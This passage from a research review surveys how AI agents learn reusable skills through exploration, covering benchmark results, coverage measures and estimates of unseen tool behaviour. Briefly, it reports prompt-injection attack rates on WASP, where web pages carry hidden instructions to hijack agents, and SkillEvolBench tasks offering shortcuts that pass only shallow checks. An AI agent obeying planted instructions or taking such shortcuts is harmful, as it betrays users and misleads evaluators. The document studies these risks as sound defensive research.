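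Their agent operates websites and desktop software. It explores without assigned tasks and chooses goals from kinds of action that its library doesn't yet cover, including deletion. After each run, a model writes or updates a skill with three kinds of guidance:

- Success patterns describe what to do and how to recognise that it worked.
- Lessons describe earlier failures and how the agent recovered from them.
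- Risk guards state what must be true before the agent uses the skill. One might require it to check that the user has consented before it submits data.

On a new task, the agent checks whether the guards hold in the current situation. If they don't, it sets aside the stored actions and plans its next step from scratch, taking the warnings into account.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the skills that three methods learned on ST-WebAgentBench, which tests whether agents follow websites' policies. One of SkillHarness's 46 skills broke a policy (2.2%), compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) for SkillWeaver, which also explores without assigned tasks, and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for ASI, which learns from successful runs on training tasks. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance.

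An agent with unsafe skills can do worse than one with no skills. Without skills, the agent completed 11.5% of the tasks while following the policies. The rate fell to 8.2% with SkillWeaver's skills and rose to 26.4% with SkillHarness's. On WASP, a benchmark in which web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, attacks against SkillHarness succeeded 1.2% of the time, and 10.8% of the time when Chen and colleagues removed the limits.

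Removing the stored action sequences changed neither the success rate nor the attack rate on WASP. The results seem to depend mostly on the written guidance, which a person can read and correct.

The guards depend on a written safety policy, without which SkillHarness doesn't save the risks it detects. The guards are also based on risks that arose during exploration, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can miss unfamiliar ones. An agent may therefore have to make an unwanted payment, or come close to making one, before it learns to ask first, so this exploration still needs a sandbox.

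## What does guided exploration still miss?

In a sandbox, an agent can safely try every tool on its list, including those that delete files or send money, but it may still be unable to use some of them afterwards. Some tools fail every time, some work only in combination with others, and some need a permission the agent lacks. Even when exploration produces a skill, the agent may never read it.

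### Tools that never succeed

SkillX learns only from successful runs. If every run that uses a tool fails, the library gains no skill for it, however long the agent spent exploring.

This can happen even when the tool works. If the agent has a 10% chance of completing a task that depends on the tool, four attempts will all fail 66% of the time. With a 5% chance, that rises to 81%. The hardest tools to use are therefore the least likely to get a skill, although written help would probably matter most for them. The agent may return to such a tool because of its recorded failures, but the library has no notes on what went wrong.

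One remedy is to learn from the failures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, describe a system called SkillPlumber that starts with a skill the model wrote before attempting the task. When a run fails, a model that doesn't see the result labels each instruction in the skill:

- "Follow" means the agent did what the instruction required.
- "Not-follow" means the situation arose but the agent did something else.
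- "Not covered" means the situation never arose.

A second model uses the labels to judge whether an instruction was wrong or the agent ignored a good one. It then rewrites the skill and predicts what will change, and a fresh agent tries again. The cycle ends at the first success or after five revisions.

GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without skills, 90 with the initial skills and 143 with the revised skills. Extra attempts account for part of that gain. On one of the three benchmarks, which has 87 tasks, revision raised the total from 35 to 59, but the agent also solved 48 tasks at least once when Tan and colleagues ran the unrevised skills five more times. The revised skills were also more reliable: on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had first failed, it solved an average of 22 per rerun with them and seven with the initial skills.

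SkillPlumber revises and scores each skill on the same task, so these results don't show that the lessons carry over to new tasks. It also needs a test that reports success or failure. On the same benchmark, 28 of the 52 tasks remained unsolved. For a tool that still doesn't work after several revisions, a short warning may be the most useful thing to store.

### Combinations and settings

A single call tests a tool with one set of arguments. A search tool with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, but a record that only counts calls would show the tool as covered after the first. Software testers often test every combination of values for each pair of settings instead of every full configuration, which takes six well-chosen calls for ten on/off settings. An agent could do the same if the documentation listed the settings and none of them conflicted.

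Combinations of tools are harder to cover than single tools. AppWorld's tools form 104,196 pairs and about 15.8 million groups of three. Even if each of SkillX's 90 exploration rollouts used ten new pairs, together they would cover less than 1% of the pairs. Explorers that work from a list of neglected tools also have no such list for pairs.

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents combine what they have learned. Their benchmark, *SkillEvolBench*, has 180 tasks in 30 families, each built around one procedure, such as retrying a failed request or checking a table's columns before querying it. An agent practises on three tasks from each family, and a model writes skills from the agent's runs and the test feedback. Lei and colleagues then freeze these skills and give the agent three harder tasks from the same family. The first hides the need for the skill inside a broader request,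 the second offers a shortcut that passes only shallow checks, and the third requires the skill together with others.

Practising each skill separately evidently did little to help agents combine them. Ten models attempted the 30 combination tasks. Without skills, they succeeded in 66 of 300 runs (22.0%). When the skill library could be changed after every practice attempt, they succeeded in 71 (23.7%). In data processing, the average success rate across all the methods tested was 69.8% on the shortcut tasks but only 4.5% on the combination tasks. In communication and scheduling, no method succeeded on any combination task. The combination tasks are probably harder for other reasons too.

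A developer can narrow the search to pairs of tools in which one tool's output supplies the other's input, as ToolExpNet does. That search would still miss tools that are related only because a user needs both for a task, such as a calendar tool and a payment tool when the user wants to check their calendar before sending a payment.

### Permissions and rare states

Some tools remain unavailable however often the agent tries them. If an ordinary account calls an endpoint reserved for administrators, it will get the same refusal every time. A developer can give the agent test accounts with different roles, and report the tools that no account can use as a separate group. Leaving them out of the total would make coverage look better than it is.

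Rare states cause a similar problem. A tool for disputing a card payment may work only if the account contains a payment that qualifies. If one rollout in 200 produces such a payment, 90 rollouts have a 36% chance of producing at least one. Raising the chance to 90% would take 460 rollouts. Creating the payment in the sandbox takes much less work, but the developer has to think of it first. CoEvolve's signal for rare behaviour can't help until the behaviour has occurred at least once.

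Written skills can have the same gap. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a skill for totalling a shop's orders includes an instruction to subtract refunds. The run contained no refunds, so the instruction was labelled "not covered", because the run's success or failure couldn't show whether it was right. Their system instructs the model that revises the skill not to remove an instruction merely because its situation never arose. A developer could use the label to decide which states to create next.

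### Skills the agent has but does not use

An agent can also leave a good skill unread. *SkillBrowser* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) let agents search a fixed collection of 26,262 skills whenever they judged they needed help. The table shows the results of 100 runs per model on ToolQA, a test that requires several steps of tool use. The last column gives the success rate when the agent received the right skill without having to search.

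| Model | Runs with a search | Searches that found the right skill | Success rate | Success rate with the right skill supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 88% | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 54% | 44% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90% | 73% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 61% | 43% | 71% |
| GLM-5.1 | 34% | 100% | 51% | 73% |

GLM-5.1 found the right skill every time it searched, but it searched in only 34% of its runs. If those runs succeeded at the 73% rate, the other 66% succeeded about 40% of the time, close to the 37% to 39% that GLM-5.1 scored when it received only the wrong skills. Better skills would not have helped much in the runs where the agent never searched.

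SkillX avoids this problem by putting up to eight skills into the prompt before the agent starts. But a search made at the start can miss the right skill. When Ye, Jiang and Guo retrieved skills using only the original ToolQA question, neither of the two search methods they tried found the right skill in any run. The question described what the user wanted to know, not the procedure for finding it. SkillX searches with a draft plan instead of the request, which should help if the plan includes the neglected tool.

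Skills the agent doesn't need can also lower its accuracy. On tasks from four other tests that the models could already solve without skills, accuracy was 93.2% when the system always inserted skills, compared with 97.9% when the agent decided whether to search. But an agent given that choice can fail to consult skills it needs. GPT-5.4 mini got 70 logic problems wrong without skills but right with the correct one. When it could choose, it consulted a skill on only 4.3% of these problems and solved 11.4% of them, compared with 64.3% solved when skills were always inserted.

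Exploration adds skills to the agent's library, and a larger library can make each skill harder to find. On a test of theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right skill 71.2% of the time when it saw four skill descriptions, but only 7.1% of the time when it saw 512. The set-up also matters, since the same model loaded the right skill 99.5% of the time in a separate comparison with 16 descriptions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded instead, in *SkillsBench*, that finding skills is usually not the main obstacle. In their tests, agents often failed after they had opened the relevant skill. However, each task came with its own small set of skills, and 66 of the 87 tasks had three or fewer. Their conclusion seems right for a short list chosen for the task. An explorer's library is closer to that case at first, but finding the right skill gets harder with every round.

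### When more skills don't help

SkillsBench also shows that the benefit of skills depends on who writes them. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When Li, Liu and colleagues had the model write its own skills in three of those combinations, success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills.

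Earlier results showed less harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points in the February version of the benchmark, which used seven combinations of agent and model. The initial skills that Tan and colleagues tested with GPT-5.5 also made little difference. So self-written skills are not always harmful, but neither result shows much benefit from writing them in advance.

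Li, Liu and colleagues examined some of the failures and found that in ten of 12 runs with skills prepared in advance, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. They had chosen runs with unusually large differences, so this proportion isn't an estimate of how often agents leave skills unused. In another case, the agent used up the run writing a skill before it could do the task. A skill for measuring vital signs by radar had a script with checks too loose to catch its own implausible answer.

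These agents wrote their skills before solving the task, whereas SkillX's skills come from successful runs. SkillEvolBench is a closer comparison because its skills also come from experience. The table shows these results alongside SkillX's gains, all measured against agents without skills.

| Who wrote the skills, and when | Test | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
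| People, from existing expertise | SkillsBench | +16.6 |
| The same model, before attempting the task | SkillsBench | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| The same model, updating after every practice attempt | SkillEvolBench | +0.4 |
| The same model, after the first attempt and later failures | SkillEvolBench | −2.6 |
| The same model, from successful runs (SkillX) | AppWorld, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2 and +3.6 |
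| A stronger model, from successful runs (SkillX) | AppWorld, Qwen3-32B | +7.4 |

The SkillEvolBench figures come from the harder tasks that follow practice, with 900 runs across ten models. At that sample size, the 0.4-point gain is four more successes, which could easily be chance. The 2.6-point loss is 23 fewer successes.

SkillX probably does better partly because AppWorld's test tasks use the same apps as its training tasks. In SkillEvolBench, agents whose skills lowered their scores by 2.6 points on the harder tasks scored 4.0 points higher on average when they repeated their practice tasks with the finished library. Their skills worked best on tasks similar to the ones they had learned from. SkillX's largest gains also come from a stronger model writing skills for a weaker one, so they are weaker evidence of what an agent can teach itself.

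Lei and colleagues say that updating skills more often can widen "coverage" but can also fill the skill library with details that mattered only once. By coverage they seem to mean success on later tasks rather than the share of tools an agent has used. They also required the model to add or update a supporting file, such as a script or template, whenever it changed a skill. The libraries grew, but the average success rate with self-written skills was 1.1 points lower than with no skills. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 37.8% to 40.0%.

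On average, agents did better with condensed records of their practice runs and no skills than with any of the skill libraries. Their success rate on the harder tasks was 37.6% with these records, compared with 34.7% without any help and 35.1% with self-written skills updated after every attempt. Summarising a run apparently discards details that matter later. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that raw tool responses helped an agent more than short notes it made while probing.

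A developer could therefore keep the record of a successful exploration alongside the skill and test each new skill on tasks that the agent didn't practise. Putting fewer skills in the prompt may also help. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three human-written skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The tasks differed, so the number of skills may not be the cause, but the difference in gains is a reason to check whether SkillX's limit of eight is too high.

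### The case for staying near demonstrations

Trying every possible action may be the wrong aim. In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) study robots. A robot that tried every possible arm movement could spend almost all its time on useless ones, and they call uniform coverage of such a large space "infeasible or, at the very least, extremely wasteful". Their robots explore only among behaviours that appear in demonstrations, favouring those they haven't tried recently.

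Their formula for coverage makes the disagreement with SkillX precise. When there is a fixed set of states, it is

coverage = 1 / Σₛ [1 / (N(s) + λ)]

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and λ is a positive constant. To apply the formula to tools, treat each tool as a state and set λ to 1. An agent that calls three tools six times each scores 2.33. An agent that calls two of them nine times each and ignores the third scores only 0.83, because the neglected tool dominates the sum.

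Wagenmaker and colleagues then limit the sum to states that the demonstrators visit often enough. If no demonstration used the third tool, it drops out of the sum. The agent that ignored it now scores 5, while the agent that tried all three scores 3.5. Under the restricted measure, an agent can therefore score higher by neglecting the tools that SkillX is designed to reach.

The restriction works well for robots. In one simulated test, each scene allowed several tasks, and the robot had to complete a particular one without being told which. The trained policy, which took its earlier attempts as input, needed only a third to half as many attempts as plain imitation of the demonstrations. Adding random noise to an imitating robot's movements also helped it find the right task, but made it much less successful when it was told which task to do.

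Unlike a space of arm movements, a list of tools is finite, and someone built each tool for a purpose, so calling all of AppWorld's 457 endpoints is a reasonable goal. Limiting exploration to what the demonstrations show also works poorly when there are few of them. An agent that stayed within AppWorld's training tasks would never learn to use Amazon or Gmail.

The argument for staying close to the demonstrations is much stronger for combinations and settings, where most possibilities are pointless. It is also stronger when the demonstrations already show nearly everything users need, or when an unfamiliar call could do damage. A sensible compromise is to explore the list of tools evenly but use demonstrated workflows to decide how to combine them. For example, an agent that has never downloaded a Spotify receipt should try it, but it can start from the login and listing steps it has seen.

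Research on software testing also gives a reason not to pursue coverage for its own sake. *Automatic Web Testing Using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced WebExplor, which explores websites to find faults. On some sites, it exposed more failures at lower code coverage (the share of the site's code that ran). A fault may depend on the order of actions or the data involved, and code coverage measures neither.

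### Estimating what remains unseen

Nobody has a full list of the ways an agent's tools can behave, but the results so far can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and tests as a way of sampling them.

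Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls and a developer sorts the results into 60 kinds, such as "empty list" or "payment refused for lack of funds". If 20 of those kinds appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next call produces a new kind of result is 20/400, or 5%.

This works because any of the 400 results could have come last. The last result would have been new only if no other call had produced the same kind of result, which is true of 20 of the 400, or 5%.

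The 5% is a share of future calls, not a share of all possible behaviours. A related formula from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 10, the agent has probably missed at least 20 kinds. Neither formula shows how serious they are. An unseen result could be a harmless formatting error or a payment to the wrong person.

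Both estimates assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same fixed set of probabilities. Guided exploration breaks this assumption because each choice depends on what the agent has already seen. The error can go in either direction:

- An agent that calls each of AppWorld's 457 endpoints exactly once has f₁ = 457 and n = 457. Applied to tools, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next call will reach a new one, when none are left.
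- An agent that calls each new tool twice before moving on has f₁ = 0. After it has tried 50 tools, the formula gives no chance of finding another, although 407 remain.

Guidance also changes between rounds as the agent gains skills, so early and later results may come from quite different behaviour. Even unguided calls aren't fully independent, because one rollout may repeat the same login and search several times.

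A better approach is to set aside some rollouts for measurement, keeping the skill library fixed and giving the agent no guidance from the record. Each rollout should start from a randomly chosen user request and count as one observation. If ten kinds of result each appear in only one of 50 such rollouts, the next rollout should produce about 0.2 new kinds on average (10/50).

That figure describes what users are likely to encounter, which is often what a developer needs to know before release. It leaves out any tool that none of the test accounts has permission to use, because that tool can't appear in the sample.
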